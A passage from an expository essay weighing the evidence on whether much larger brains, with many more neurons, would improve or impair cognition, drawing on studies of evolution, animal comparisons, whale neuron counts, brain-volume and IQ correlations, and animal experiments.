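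It is harder to explain why human brains are not larger by limits on what evolution could produce. Elephants and whales have larger brains than ours, so selection can produce them. Lack of time is not a convincing explanation either. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a recessive mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in 10,000 people to half the population, while human brains grew over roughly 2.5 million years. Many such mutations might have been necessary, but the 2021 chapter notes that the rapid growth of human brains suggests fairly simple genetic control. It also cites an estimate that selection on human brain weight was very weak during the Pleistocene (the ice ages). If growth was genetically easy and selection for it was weak, the benefits of a slightly larger brain probably only just outweighed the drawbacks.

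Selection can also fail to produce a large, helpful change if every small step towards it does harm. The human appendix may be an example. Losing it might be an advantage, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't easily remove it bit by bit. A much larger brain might likewise work only if its wiring, cell types and blood supply all changed together. This would explain why it never evolved, but it would also support the malfunction view, because adding neurons alone would be one of the harmful partial changes.

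The demands of food, birth and childhood are enough to explain why evolution stopped enlarging human brains, whether or not larger ones would malfunction. The absence of larger human brains is therefore poor evidence that they would have hidden faults. These demands do not rule out such faults, however. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that there may be more than one sufficient reason why evolution did not make a change.

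### Can there be too much of a mental ability?

Psychologists who study drugs for attention and memory have another reason to doubt that more is always better. Many tasks require people to decide when to stop one thing and start another, so people can do worse by persisting either too little or too much. Suppose the total reward after t seconds on a task is 1 − e^(−0.6t), which rises quickly and then levels off, and that switching to another task takes 5 seconds. Switching after about 2.9 seconds earns the most reward per second, and staying for 12 seconds earns 44% less. This could be why stimulants often help people who do badly without them but do little for people who already do well, or even make them do worse.

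Improving one ability can also harm another. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because he noticed every change of expression and saw a different face each time. If natural selection has already produced the best compromise between two abilities, then when one is improved further, the harm to the other will outweigh the gain.

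These trade-offs are a stronger objection to drugs than to extra neurons. A drug that increases focus can take a person from too little focus to too much. Extra neurons wouldn't necessarily make anyone more persistent, and they could ease a trade-off that exists only because two abilities compete for the same tissue. Shereshevskii's case is more troubling, because a brain with far more storage might keep details that are better ignored. But it is a single case, and nobody has shown that his memory came from having more neurons.

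### Are mental disorders a price of large brains?

Some researchers think the evolution of the human brain has already raised our risk of mental disorder. Duński and Pękowska note that schizophrenia affects almost 1% of adults and autism 1 to 2%. Both are strongly heritable, and people with either condition have fewer children on average, so we might expect selection to have made the genes behind them rarer. These genes may have persisted because some of them were useful in human evolution.

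Genetic evidence links genes involved in brain growth to the risk of disorder. The *NOTCH2NL* genes, for example, are in a region of chromosome 1 that is sometimes missing or duplicated. People missing a copy tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy tend to have large ones. Studies have linked losses to schizophrenia and gains to autism. But these changes usually affect several neighbouring genes too, so it is hard to say which gene is responsible. The region also contains many similar sequences, which make copying errors more likely. Some of the added risk may therefore come from the way the genes multiplied rather than from the larger brains they helped to produce.

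A region of chromosome 16 is a less convincing example. Modern humans have three to eight copies of a gene there called *BOLA2*, while Neanderthals had one. Losses and duplications of the region are among the most common genetic causes of developmental disorders. Neurons that researchers grew from cells missing one copy of the region were overactive, which fits the idea that a brain needs the right amount of each gene to control its activity. However, the extra copies of *BOLA2* may have spread because they protect against iron deficiency. In that case the disorders would be a side effect of handling iron better, not of having a larger brain.

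*A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* (Starr and Fraser, 2025) provides stronger evidence of selection. Starr and Fraser compared gene activity in more than a million cortical neurons from six species and found that common types of neuron usually evolve more slowly than rare ones. But in the human lineage, the most common type, an upper-layer neuron that links different areas of the cortex, changed much faster than its abundance would predict. In these neurons, genes linked to autism were less active in humans than in chimpanzees.

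Differences in diet, age or surroundings could have caused this, so Starr and Fraser also used previously published data from organoids of fused human and chimpanzee cells. Both species' genes were in the same cells, so any difference in their activity had to come from the DNA near each gene. Without selection, the human version should be less active in about half of the genes. Among 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed in the human lineage, the human version was less active in 27. Genes that had changed in the chimpanzee lineage showed no such bias.

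This is good evidence that selection favoured lower activity in many of these genes. Linking that to how common autism is requires a further assumption, that autism becomes likely when the activity of certain genes falls below some threshold. Starr and Fraser illustrate this with the gene *DLG4*, which is 2.5 times as active in chimpanzees as in humans. Losing one of its two copies causes autism in people. A chimpanzee that lost one copy would still have 25% more activity than a typical human, so it might be unaffected. But nobody has measured such a threshold in chimpanzees, and autism rates in the two species are difficult to compare.

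The study also measured gene activity, not the number of neurons. It does not show how the change benefited our ancestors, or that the benefit was related to brain size. According to Stanford University (2025), Fraser said the results do not necessarily mean that autism itself was an advantage. Autism is a poor example of a brain that has simply gone wrong, since autistic people often have sharper perception and pay closer attention to detail.

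*Approaching motor and language deficits in autism from below* describes a more general hypothesis that recently evolved networks are easier to disrupt because they have weaker ways of compensating for damage. If that is true, a brain with ten times the neurons would be especially fragile, because natural selection would have had no time to make it robust. This is still only a conjecture.

About 97% of adults have neither autism nor schizophrenia, so even if the tripling of the human brain had caused every case of both, it would not have made most brains malfunction. Enlarging the brain tenfold in one step might go much worse, because our ancestors' brains grew slowly enough for selection to remove many of the failures.

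## Do abilities follow neuron counts across species?

Some lineages have evolved very large brains and others very dense ones, and the four views predict different abilities for them. If the number of neurons determines ability, a crow and a monkey with equally many neurons in the pallium (the region of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex) should be about equally capable. An elephant, with 5.6 billion cortical neurons, should rank above a baboon and below a chimpanzee. If long distances slow a brain down, birds should do better than other animals with as many neurons, and elephants and whales should do worse. If organisation matters most, there may be no single ranking, and the order should change with the task and the animal's body. The malfunction view predicts little here, because selection has had millions of years to adjust the brains of every living species. Only its crudest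 form, in which great size alone makes a brain malfunction, predicts problems for elephants and whales.

### Two tests of self-control

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes results that MacLean and colleagues published in 2014 for 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched it move to another. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the cylinder task, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get the food inside. It then faced a transparent cylinder, and made an error if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. Absolute brain volume best predicted success, and the size of a species' social groups did not strongly predict it.

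These tests are narrow. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a useless movement, which is fairly undemanding, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The cylinder task requires only holding back the movement. Like Deaner and colleagues' study of primates, the paper related scores to brain size, so it can't show whether neuron number matters more.

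### The problem of shared ancestry

Related species are not independent evidence, as the comparisons of monkeys with rodents showed. Suppose three monkey species each have a billion cortical neurons and solve 80% of the problems in a test, while three lemur species each have a tenth as many neurons and solve 40%. All six species fit the idea that more neurons increase ability, but the monkeys may have inherited both their neuron count and their ability from one ancestor, and the lemurs theirs from another. The differences in neuron count and ability would then have arisen only once, along with every other difference between monkeys and lemurs, and any of those could have caused the difference in ability.

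Biologists correct for this by giving less weight to similarities that close relatives could have inherited from a shared ancestor. In effect, they test whether lineages that gained more neurons than their relatives also gained more ability. In the example, the monkeys don't differ from one another and neither do the lemurs, so the correction leaves hardly any evidence.

Correcting for shared ancestry narrows MacLean and colleagues' result. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, brain size and self-control were then clearly linked among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. The paper also compares animal groups on the A-not-B task, where an animal choosing at random among three cups would be right a third of the time. Monkeys and apes did reliably better than that, but rodents, birds, and lemurs and their close relatives did not.

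The tests covered only three species of birds and six of lemurs and their relatives, too few to show that brain size makes no difference in those groups. The positive result is more relevant to an enlarged human brain because humans belong to the group where the link was found.

### Primates and their bodies

Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicts a primate's ability better than its encephalization quotient, and this finding has held up fairly well. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* lists absolute brain size and the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain as the two best predictors in studies of primates.

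*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites some studies that disagree and describes an objection based on body size. A larger body may need more of the brain to run it, so of two species with equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more capacity left for thinking. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that elephants and whales use more brain tissue for bodily functions than humans do. But body size doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern in primates. *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* reports a link between brain size and scores on cognitive tests even after accounting for body mass.

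Few studies have used neuron counts directly. Jensen and colleagues (2025) argue that the number of neurons in the forebrain is the best brain-based predictor of ability in birds and mammals, and cite 16 articles in support. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar and colleagues reply that none of the 16 considered neuron counts directly. They know of only one study that used measured counts and corrected for shared ancestry between species. In that study, Sol and colleagues found that both the absolute number of neurons and the number relative to body size predicted how often bird species invent new ways of feeding in the wild. This supports the neuron-count view, but only for one kind of behaviour in one class of animals.

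The effect of neuron number is also hard to separate from the effect of body size. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for about 90% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons among primates, about 80% among mammals and 60% among birds. Even humans have roughly the number expected for a primate of our weight. Larger animals also tend to live longer, so species with more neurons may do better partly because they have more time to learn.

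### Small brains with many neurons

Birds are a better test of whether intelligence follows neuron count or brain mass, because their neurons are small and tightly packed. The figures below come from *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It used Olkowicz and colleagues' 2016 measurements of bird brains.

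| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 180 million |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 96 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150 million |
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 106 million |

The totals understate the birds' advantage. Most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, while most of a parrot's are in the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium. An owl monkey has about 0.44 billion neurons in its cortex. A grey parrot must have more than 0.8 billion in its telencephalon, though its brain weighs little more than half as much.

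Birds with densely packed neurons do well in many tests. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family are more willing than most other non-human animals to wait for a larger reward. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws matched great apes at holding back useless movements, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also did well. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that once more birds had been tested, absolute brain size no longer looked like the best predictor of performance across distantly related animals. It also questions whether the cylinder task is a fair test of parrots.

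These results are strong evidence against brain mass as a measure of ability. They favour neuron number, but that doesn't explain everything either. A rook, another member of the crow family, has 1.5 billion neurons in its whole brain, while a chimpanzee has 6 or 7 billion in its cortex alone. If the rook's relatives can equal apes, they do so with far fewer neurons. The cylinder task may be too easy to separate good performers from excellent ones. But the short distances between the birds' neurons could also help, as Roth and Dicke's emphasis on speed would suggest.

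A bird's pallium also has clusters of neurons instead of the six layers of the mammalian neocortex. Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago, so at least two arrangements that support complex behaviour seem to have evolved. The six-layered cortex is therefore probably not essential to intelligence, but we can't infer from this whether either arrangement would keep working at ten times the human number of neurons.

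### A survey of matched birds and monkeys

AI Impacts used the four animals in the table to compare the effect of neuron number with the effect of having a bird's or a primate's brain. The investigator searched journals for reports of how each animal and its close relatives behave in the wild, and wrote short descriptions that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. The 83 raters seem to have been 77 online workers, whose answers showed that they understood the task, and a panel of six that included the investigator. The workers rated the complexity of each animal's tool use, navigation and choice of shelter, social life and care of young.

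Squirrel monkeys and macaws, which have about 3 billion neurons, had higher overall scores than owl monkeys and grey parrots, which have about half as many. Neither birds nor primates scored higher as a group. Most of the difference came from tool use, which the raters considered the best evidence of intelligence. On that measure, squirrel monkeys beat owl monkeys by 3.7 points and macaws beat grey parrots by 3.6, while squirrel monkeys and macaws scored almost the same. But on navigation and shelter, owl monkeys beat macaws by 1.5 points despite having half as many neurons.

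The evidence on tool use is limited. AI Impacts found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so it treated both as animals that don't. But captive grey parrots do use tools, and much of the information about wild ones came from two sources by the same author, so wild grey parrots might use tools without anyone having recorded it.

Having 83 raters doesn't help much either, because more raters give a more precise measure of what people think of the four descriptions, but the sample is still only four animals. If neuron number had no effect and the animals were ranked in random order, the two with more neurons would still take the top two places one time in six. Most of the raters were not experts, and nobody had tested the method on animals whose abilities were already known.

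The survey matched animals by their total number of neurons, but the usual theory concerns neurons in the cortex and pallium, and it predicts that grey parrots should score higher than owl monkeys. The parrots scored 0.9 points higher in social life but 1.0 lower in navigation, and there was no comparison for tool use. The survey is weak evidence that doubling the neurons matters more than whether the brain belongs to a bird or a primate, which is close to what AI Impacts concluded.

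### How many neurons does a whale have?

Whales could refute the neuron-count view if they have as many cortical neurons as some researchers have estimated. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues used brain slices from ten long-finned pilot whales to estimate an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the usual human figure. They argued that if neuron number determined ability, pilot whales should be cognitively superior to humans, and concluded that such counts are of limited use for comparing distantly related animals.

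Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, sampled four places in the cortex of a killer whale and concluded that the species has more cortical neurons than any other mammal. Their figures for neuron density and grey matter imply about 43 billion.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues got a much lower number in 2025 when they dissolved half of a minke whale's brain. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with the 12.8 billion that Eriksen and Pakkenberg had estimated from slices of the same species' brains in 2007. The new figure was no surprise to the laboratory. In 2014, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* had proposed that whales follow the same rule as their hoofed relatives, such as cattle and giraffes. Applying that kind of rule to the other two whales gives numbers far below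 the earlier estimates:

| Whale | Brain mass | Cortical neurons from slices | Cortical neurons from dissolved tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion (counted) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 billion | 3.5 billion (predicted) |
| Killer whale | 6.2 kg | about 43 billion | 4.8 billion (predicted) |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the older studies examined too little tissue. The 2007 study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted no more than 215 neurons per brain. The counting frames were probably so small that they contained less than one neuron on average, and 12 or 13 slices could easily miss differences in density across the cortex.

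This explanation is incomplete. Each neuron that Eriksen and Pakkenberg counted represented about 60 million. The ratio was the same in the human brains that Walløe and colleagues sliced, yet the human total was only slightly higher than the usual one from dissolved tissue. Counting about 200 neurons should by itself cause random errors of about 7% in either direction, not a fourfold overestimate. Uneven density can't easily explain the gap either, because the densest block of grey matter in the dissolved minke brain had about 4,500 neurons per milligram, while the older total implies an average of about 11,300 across the whole cortex.

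One of the two methods probably has a systematic error. Counting neurons in slices would overestimate the total if the samples came mostly from dense layers, since the outermost layer of a whale's cortex is thick and has few neurons. Ridgway and colleagues averaged the layers as if they were equally thick. But even if the outermost layer made up a third of the cortex and the rest was divided equally among the other layers, correcting that assumption would lower the killer whale's total by only about a fifth.

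Counting neurons in dissolved tissue would give too low a total if the antibody that marks them failed to stick to many of the whale's neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues defend their method by noting that their count of other cells, 133 billion, is close to the number expected from the older study. This is only weak reassurance, because mistaking the missing 9.6 billion neurons for other cells would have raised that count by only about 7%.

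The lower figure is still more likely to be right. It agrees with a rule that the laboratory had published before counting the whale's neurons, while the slice method gives some results that are hard to believe. For example, it gives the harbour porpoise 14.9 billion cortical neurons, almost as many as a human has, although the porpoise's brain is about a third the size of a bottlenose dolphin's. Even Ridgway and colleagues consider that number extreme.

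But the new count comes from one animal, and Herculano-Houzel, whose theory it supports, is a co-author of the study. An early study of fin whales found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram. At that density, the minke would have between 7 and 8 billion neurons in its grey matter. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues kept the other half of their whale's brain intact for study under the microscope. The best way to settle the dispute would be to count neurons thoroughly in slices from that half, as Miller and colleagues did for a chimpanzee.

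### What the whale counts would mean

If pilot whales really have 37 billion cortical neurons, either they are more intelligent than people or the neuron-count view is wrong as a general rule for mammals. The cognitive abilities of pilot whales are largely unknown. Bottlenose dolphins, which are easier to study, can understand symbols and seem to recognise themselves in mirrors, but this falls well short of showing that any whale or dolphin is more intelligent than a human.

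If the true number is about 3 billion, a whale has about as many cortical neurons as a baboon and fewer than half as many as a chimpanzee. The neuron-count view would then explain why whales don't outperform people. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar and colleagues withdraw their earlier argument that whales are a counterexample. This removes an objection to the view but doesn't confirm it. Few tests would be fair to both a baboon and a whale, so there is little evidence that their abilities are as similar as their neuron counts.

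Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also doubt that a whale's neuron contributes as much to ability as a primate's. Minke neurons have shorter dendrites and fewer spines than those of the giraffe, which has a much smaller brain. All the minke neurons contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with about 35% of cortical neurons in hoofed animals, so they may use some of their energy to keep the brain warm instead of processing signals. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders could also explain away a count of 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale by saying that many of them are poor. If the quality of neurons can outweigh a twofold difference in number, the number alone is not a reliable guide to ability across distantly related groups.

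### Did dinosaurs have as many neurons as monkeys?

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel extended her theory to dinosaurs, using the brain cavities of fossil skulls to estimate how many forebrain neurons they had. She argued that large meat-eaters such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many of these neurons as monkeys do and shared important mental abilities with primates.

An estimate of a fossil animal's neuron count is the size of its brain cavity times the share of the cavity that the brain filled, times the density of neurons in the brain. Fossils preserve only the cavity. If the share and the density could each be wrong by a factor of three, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine. By comparison, a gorilla has about five times as many cortical neurons as a rhesus monkey, about 9 billion versus 1.7 billion.

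Caspar and colleagues criticised the estimates in 2024. They argued that many dinosaurs' brains filled much less of the skull cavity than Herculano-Houzel had assumed, and that even good neuron counts would not show how the animals behaved. Jensen and colleagues then criticised Caspar's team. Caspar's team says this criticism relied on the endothermic brain hypothesis, which holds that warm-blooded animals evolved larger, denser brains to help them find the large amounts of food they need. If dinosaurs were warm-blooded, cold-blooded reptiles might be a poor guide to their brains. But Jensen and colleagues agreed that nobody can estimate dinosaur neuron counts reliably enough to infer intelligence.

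In their further remarks of December 2025, Caspar and colleagues object that many apparently warm-blooded lineages never evolved large brains. Some meat-eating dinosaurs kept small, simply shaped brains for about 150 million years after their ancestors seem to have become warm-blooded. They add that neuron number rises with body mass in living birds and mammals, so an animal as big as *T. rex* could have had many neurons without being unusually clever.

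The critics have the stronger case, because the estimates depend on quantities that no fossil preserves. Even an exact count would not test the neuron-count view, because nobody can observe how a *T. rex* solved problems, and inferring its intelligence from its neurons assumes that the view is correct.

### Brains several times the size of ours

Elephants and the largest whales have brains at least three times as heavy as a human's, and a fin whale's brain weighs about 7 kg. These animals live for decades, find food, navigate and raise their young, so a brain does not break down just because it is heavier and its signals have to travel farther, at least up to this size.

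An elephant's brain also works with more neurons than ours has, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum. Human cortical grey matter has nearly six times as many neurons per milligram as an elephant's, so if equal volumes of brain contain about equal numbers of synapses, each of the elephant's cortical neurons has nearly six times as many inputs as one of ours. Under the primate rule, neurons in a human brain scaled up tenfold would have only 1.35 times as many inputs as ours do. Elephants therefore suggest that well-tuned neurons can handle a much larger increase without causing constant seizures.

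Large living brains are far weaker evidence about what happens when a cortex has many more neurons than a human's. If the counts from dissolved tissue are right for whales, no known animal has more cortical neurons than humans, and elephants and whales have large cortices mainly because their neurons are spread out. If the counts from slices are right instead, a killer whale's 43 billion cortical neurons would show that a cortex can have more than two and a half times the usual human number and still work. The higher counts would therefore weaken both the neuron-count view and the malfunction view. But 43 billion is only about a quarter of the 160 billion cortical neurons that the tenfold human brain would have.

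The health of elephants and whales doesn't show that a brain enlarged in one step would work, because selection had time to retune their brains. Their health is also better evidence that large brains don't malfunction than that thinking doesn't get worse with size. An elephant may think well enough to survive but more slowly than it would if the same neurons were packed into a smaller brain.

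## Do extra neurons help or harm within a species?

Two people, or two mice, have brains with the same cell types, the same layers and nearly the same genes. Comparing them therefore comes closer than comparing a human with an elephant to testing what happens when a brain gets bigger but keeps the same design. If neuron number matters, the person or mouse with more neurons should usually do better on cognitive tests. But if human brains are already close to their best size, people with the largest brains should do no better than average, or even worse.

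### Brain volume and test scores

Nobody can count the neurons in a living person, so researchers measure brain volume on a scan and compare it with scores on an intelligence test. They report the result as a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that volume accounts for.

In the first study of this kind, Willerman and colleagues (1991) scanned 40 students and found a correlation of 0.51. Estimates were lower in McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis, the 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig's group, and Gignac and Bates's 2017 reanalysis of a selection of the 2015 data. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection so far, covering more than 26,000 people.

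| Study | People | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willerman and colleagues, 1991 | 40 | 0.51 | 26% |
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Pietschnig's group, 2015 | about 8,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Gignac and Bates, 2017 | 1,758 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people only | 23,403 | 0.24 | 6% |

Journals probably published strong correlations more readily than weak ones. In the 2015 data, the average correlation was 0.30 in published reports but 0.17 in unpublished results. The gap was smaller in 2022 (0.25 and 0.21), but Pietschnig and colleagues still consider their estimate somewhat too high.

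Poor tests have the opposite effect, because random errors in the scores make any real relationship look weaker. Gignac and Bates argued that the true correlation is about 0.40 when the tests are thorough and the samples are as varied as the general population. When Pietschnig and colleagues made the same choices with the larger collection, they got 0.34. Across 432 reasonable combinations of data and method, their results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and most were in the 0.20s. So the correlation is small but almost certainly real.

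If brain size and IQ have a correlation of 0.24, we would expect someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average to score 3.6 IQ points above average. (A standard deviation measures spread and equals 15 points on the IQ scale.) If we picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided the problem of selective publication by deciding on their analysis before they ran it. They used scans of 13,608 British adults from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and allowed for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.19, or about 0.25 after correcting for the unreliability of the test, which gave people two minutes to answer 13 questions. Adding brain volume to a model that already included height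 and sex explained only another 2.1% of the variation in scores, less than the 3.6% given by squaring 0.19, because brain volume is correlated with both. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 people, but they also came from the UK Biobank, so the result is hardly independent confirmation.

Nave and colleagues also analysed the parts of the brain's volume separately. Grey matter had the strongest link with test scores (0.13), as we would expect if neurons were responsible. The links were weaker for white matter (0.06) and for the fluid in and around the brain (0.05). Yet the volume of this fluid, which contains no neurons, predicted years of education about as well as grey matter volume did. Part of the association may therefore come from something broader than neurons, such as good health and nutrition during growth.

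People with larger brains did slightly better at remembering strings of digits, with a correlation of 0.11. This fits the idea that more neurons give people more working memory, though the test was crude. Brain volume had no reliable link with reaction time, but a button-pressing test is unlikely to detect the small delay expected in a larger brain. A brain with 30% more volume is only 9% wider, which would add about 2 milliseconds to a 25-millisecond crossing between the hemispheres.

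### Volume is not neuron number

Brain volume depends on the number of neurons, but also on their size, the spread of their branches, the thickness of their axons, the other cells and the blood vessels. A brain can therefore shrink with age without losing neurons. Pittella reports that average brain weight falls by about 10% from the age of 65, but that the number of neurons stays the same. The counts in five elderly women described earlier also showed no consistent link between brain weight and the number of neurons.

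Pietschnig and colleagues conclude from the weak correlation (0.24) between brain volume and IQ that neuron number is unlikely to explain why some people are more intelligent than others. Their data don't justify that conclusion, because IQ could be more strongly correlated with neuron number than with volume. Suppose volume and neuron number have a correlation of 0.5, and volume is related to IQ only because larger brains tend to have more neurons. The correlation between neuron number and IQ would then be 0.24 ÷ 0.5 = 0.48, and neuron number would account for 23% of the variation in IQ, compared with 6% for volume. But if volume is related to IQ for other reasons, such as longer dendrites or better childhood health, neuron number could matter less than volume does, and we can't tell from scans which explanation is right.

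### Siblings and genes

Brain size and test scores could be correlated without one causing the other. Children who are well fed and well taught might grow larger brains and also do better on tests, even if the extra tissue contributed nothing. Nave and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for how deprived each person's neighbourhood was, and the correlation stayed at 0.19. But it could still come from other differences in upbringing, or from mental activity making the brain grow.

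Siblings provide a better test, because they have the same parents and usually grow up in the same home. If brain size matters, the sibling with the larger brain should tend to score higher. Earlier studies, each with fewer than 100 people, found no such tendency, according to *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019). But if the true correlation within families were 0.2, a study of 40 sibling pairs would fail to detect it about three times in four.

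Larger studies have found a link within families. Among nearly 29,000 children aged four and seven, the correlation between head circumference and IQ was 57% as strong within families as between them. Family background therefore seems to explain only part of the association. However, some children mature earlier than others, which could temporarily give them both a larger head and a better score. Lee and colleagues argue that brain size influences intelligence, based on comparisons within families and on genetic data.

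Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, report a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, meaning that variants associated with larger brains tend modestly to be associated with higher intelligence scores too. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* uses a natural experiment: each child inherits a random selection of its parents' genetic variants. Variants that give babies larger heads were associated with better test results later. The study found no evidence of a similar effect for variants that make babies longer or heavier, which suggests that brain growth matters more than growth in general.

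These methods greatly reduce the influence of upbringing, but a genetic variant could still enlarge the brain and separately improve how synapses work. It would then be associated with both brain size and intelligence even if size had no effect on intelligence. The evidence makes it likely that some of the correlation is causal, but how much of that effect comes from extra neurons is still unknown.

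### Men and women

Men have larger brains than women on average, but nearly the same average intelligence. In Nave and colleagues' sample, men's brains were about 1.6 within-sex standard deviations larger than women's. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was about 0.15 among men and 0.16 among women. If the same relationship held between the sexes, men would score almost 4 IQ points higher on average, but the actual sex differences in the cognitive tests were very small.

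It is less clear whether men also have more neurons. The averages for Danish adults given earlier would mean men have about a fifth more in the cortex. Pittella says three studies found no difference between the sexes, but one of them is the Danish study that produced those averages, so this part of the review is probably mistaken.

If the Danish averages are right, a group can have a fifth more cortical neurons with little or no gain in average ability. If men and women instead have equal numbers, brain volume is a poor guide to neuron number even when we compare large groups. Neither possibility supports the idea that a person's brain size reveals much about their intelligence.

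Other differences between the sexes complicate this comparison, though. Women's cortex is thicker on average, which may compensate for its smaller volume. Men also have larger bodies, and some of their extra brain tissue may be related to body size. Southern elephant seals are an extreme case. Males' brains are 59% heavier than females' on average (1,431 g versus 899 g, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*), but males also have far larger bodies.

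The larger collection doesn't support a general sex difference in the link between brain volume and intelligence. Across about 6,000 healthy people of each sex, Pietschnig and colleagues found the same correlation, 0.26, for men and women. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* found a reliable link among women in every group it examined, but not among men in the first two.

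### Guppies and mice

Breeding animals for brain size makes it easier to separate cause from effect. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for either large or small brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the groups clearly differed in brain size, and females from the large-brained lines were better at learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Marhounová and colleagues later counted the neurons in fish from these lines and found correspondingly more in the larger brains.

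This is some of the best evidence that a modest increase can help without changing the basic design. It doesn't prove that the extra neurons caused the improvement, because selection favours every gene that helps enlarge the brain, and some of those genes may improve learning in other ways.

Neves and colleagues tested the behaviour of ordinary mice, then counted their neurons. Mice with more neurons did not perform better. This agrees with Herculano-Houzel's opinion that differences between individuals have other causes, but it is weak evidence that the number of neurons has no effect. If the true correlation between neuron number and performance in mice were 0.24, the same as between brain volume and intelligence in people, a study would need about 130 animals to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few studies are that large when counting neurons requires dissolving every brain. Ordinary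 mice also differ less in brain size than fish selectively bred for larger or smaller brains, which makes an effect harder to detect.

### Adding neurons during development

Chenn and Walsh (2002) altered the growth of the cortex directly by giving mice a form of β-catenin that resists being broken down. This protein influences whether a cell in the developing brain divides again or becomes a neuron. In the altered mice, more cells kept dividing, and the cortex grew so much in area that it developed folds, which a normal mouse cortex lacks. The experiment showed that a simple change can produce a much larger cortical sheet, but it did not test whether the mice could think any better.

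Humans are the only living species with the gene *ARHGAP11B*. It makes some of the dividing cells in the developing cortex multiply, which mainly adds neurons to the upper layers. When researchers put the gene into small monkeys called marmosets, the fetuses developed a larger cortex with more upper-layer neurons and some folding. They ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved.

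Mice with the gene did grow up, and as adults they had a larger cortex, more upper-layer neurons, more flexible memory and less anxiety. Flexible memory means adapting when what the animal has learned no longer applies, such as when a reward moves. This is the most direct evidence that adding cortical neurons to a mammal can improve its abilities, though lower anxiety might have contributed to the improvement by making the mice more willing to explore.

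The animals fared much worse in an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2014). They gave mouse embryos a drug that expanded a group of dividing cells, which led to extra neurons in the upper layers. These mice behaved in ways that resembled autism. Their excitatory neurons had abnormal dendrites, their inhibitory neurons were distributed differently among the layers, and excitation and inhibition were out of balance.

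| Experiment | What researchers changed | Effect on the cortex | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenn and Walsh | long-lasting β-catenin in mice | much larger area, with folds | not tested |
| Marmosets with *ARHGAP11B* | added human gene | larger, with more upper-layer neurons | none known, as the animals were fetuses |
| Mice with *ARHGAP11B* | added human gene | larger, with more upper-layer neurons | more flexible memory, less anxiety |
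| Fang and colleagues | drug given to mouse embryos | more upper-layer neurons, poor balance | resembled autism |

Two of these experiments added the same broad kind of neuron to the same species, but one seemed to help and the other seemed to harm. The number of neurons added may explain some of the difference, since a brain might adjust to a small surplus but not to a large one. Timing could also matter, because the gene acts throughout the growth of the cortex, while a dose of the drug causes a burst of extra cells that may arrive before the inhibitory neurons can adapt. The drug also interferes with signals that have other roles in development, so some of the abnormalities may be unrelated to the number of neurons.

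The teams also looked for different things. Fang and colleagues tested for autism-like behaviour because they were investigating a possible cause of autism, while the researchers who added the human gene were interested in memory. A mouse could plausibly have a more flexible memory and be less sociable. A fairer comparison would use each method to add the same number of neurons, then give all the mice the same tests.

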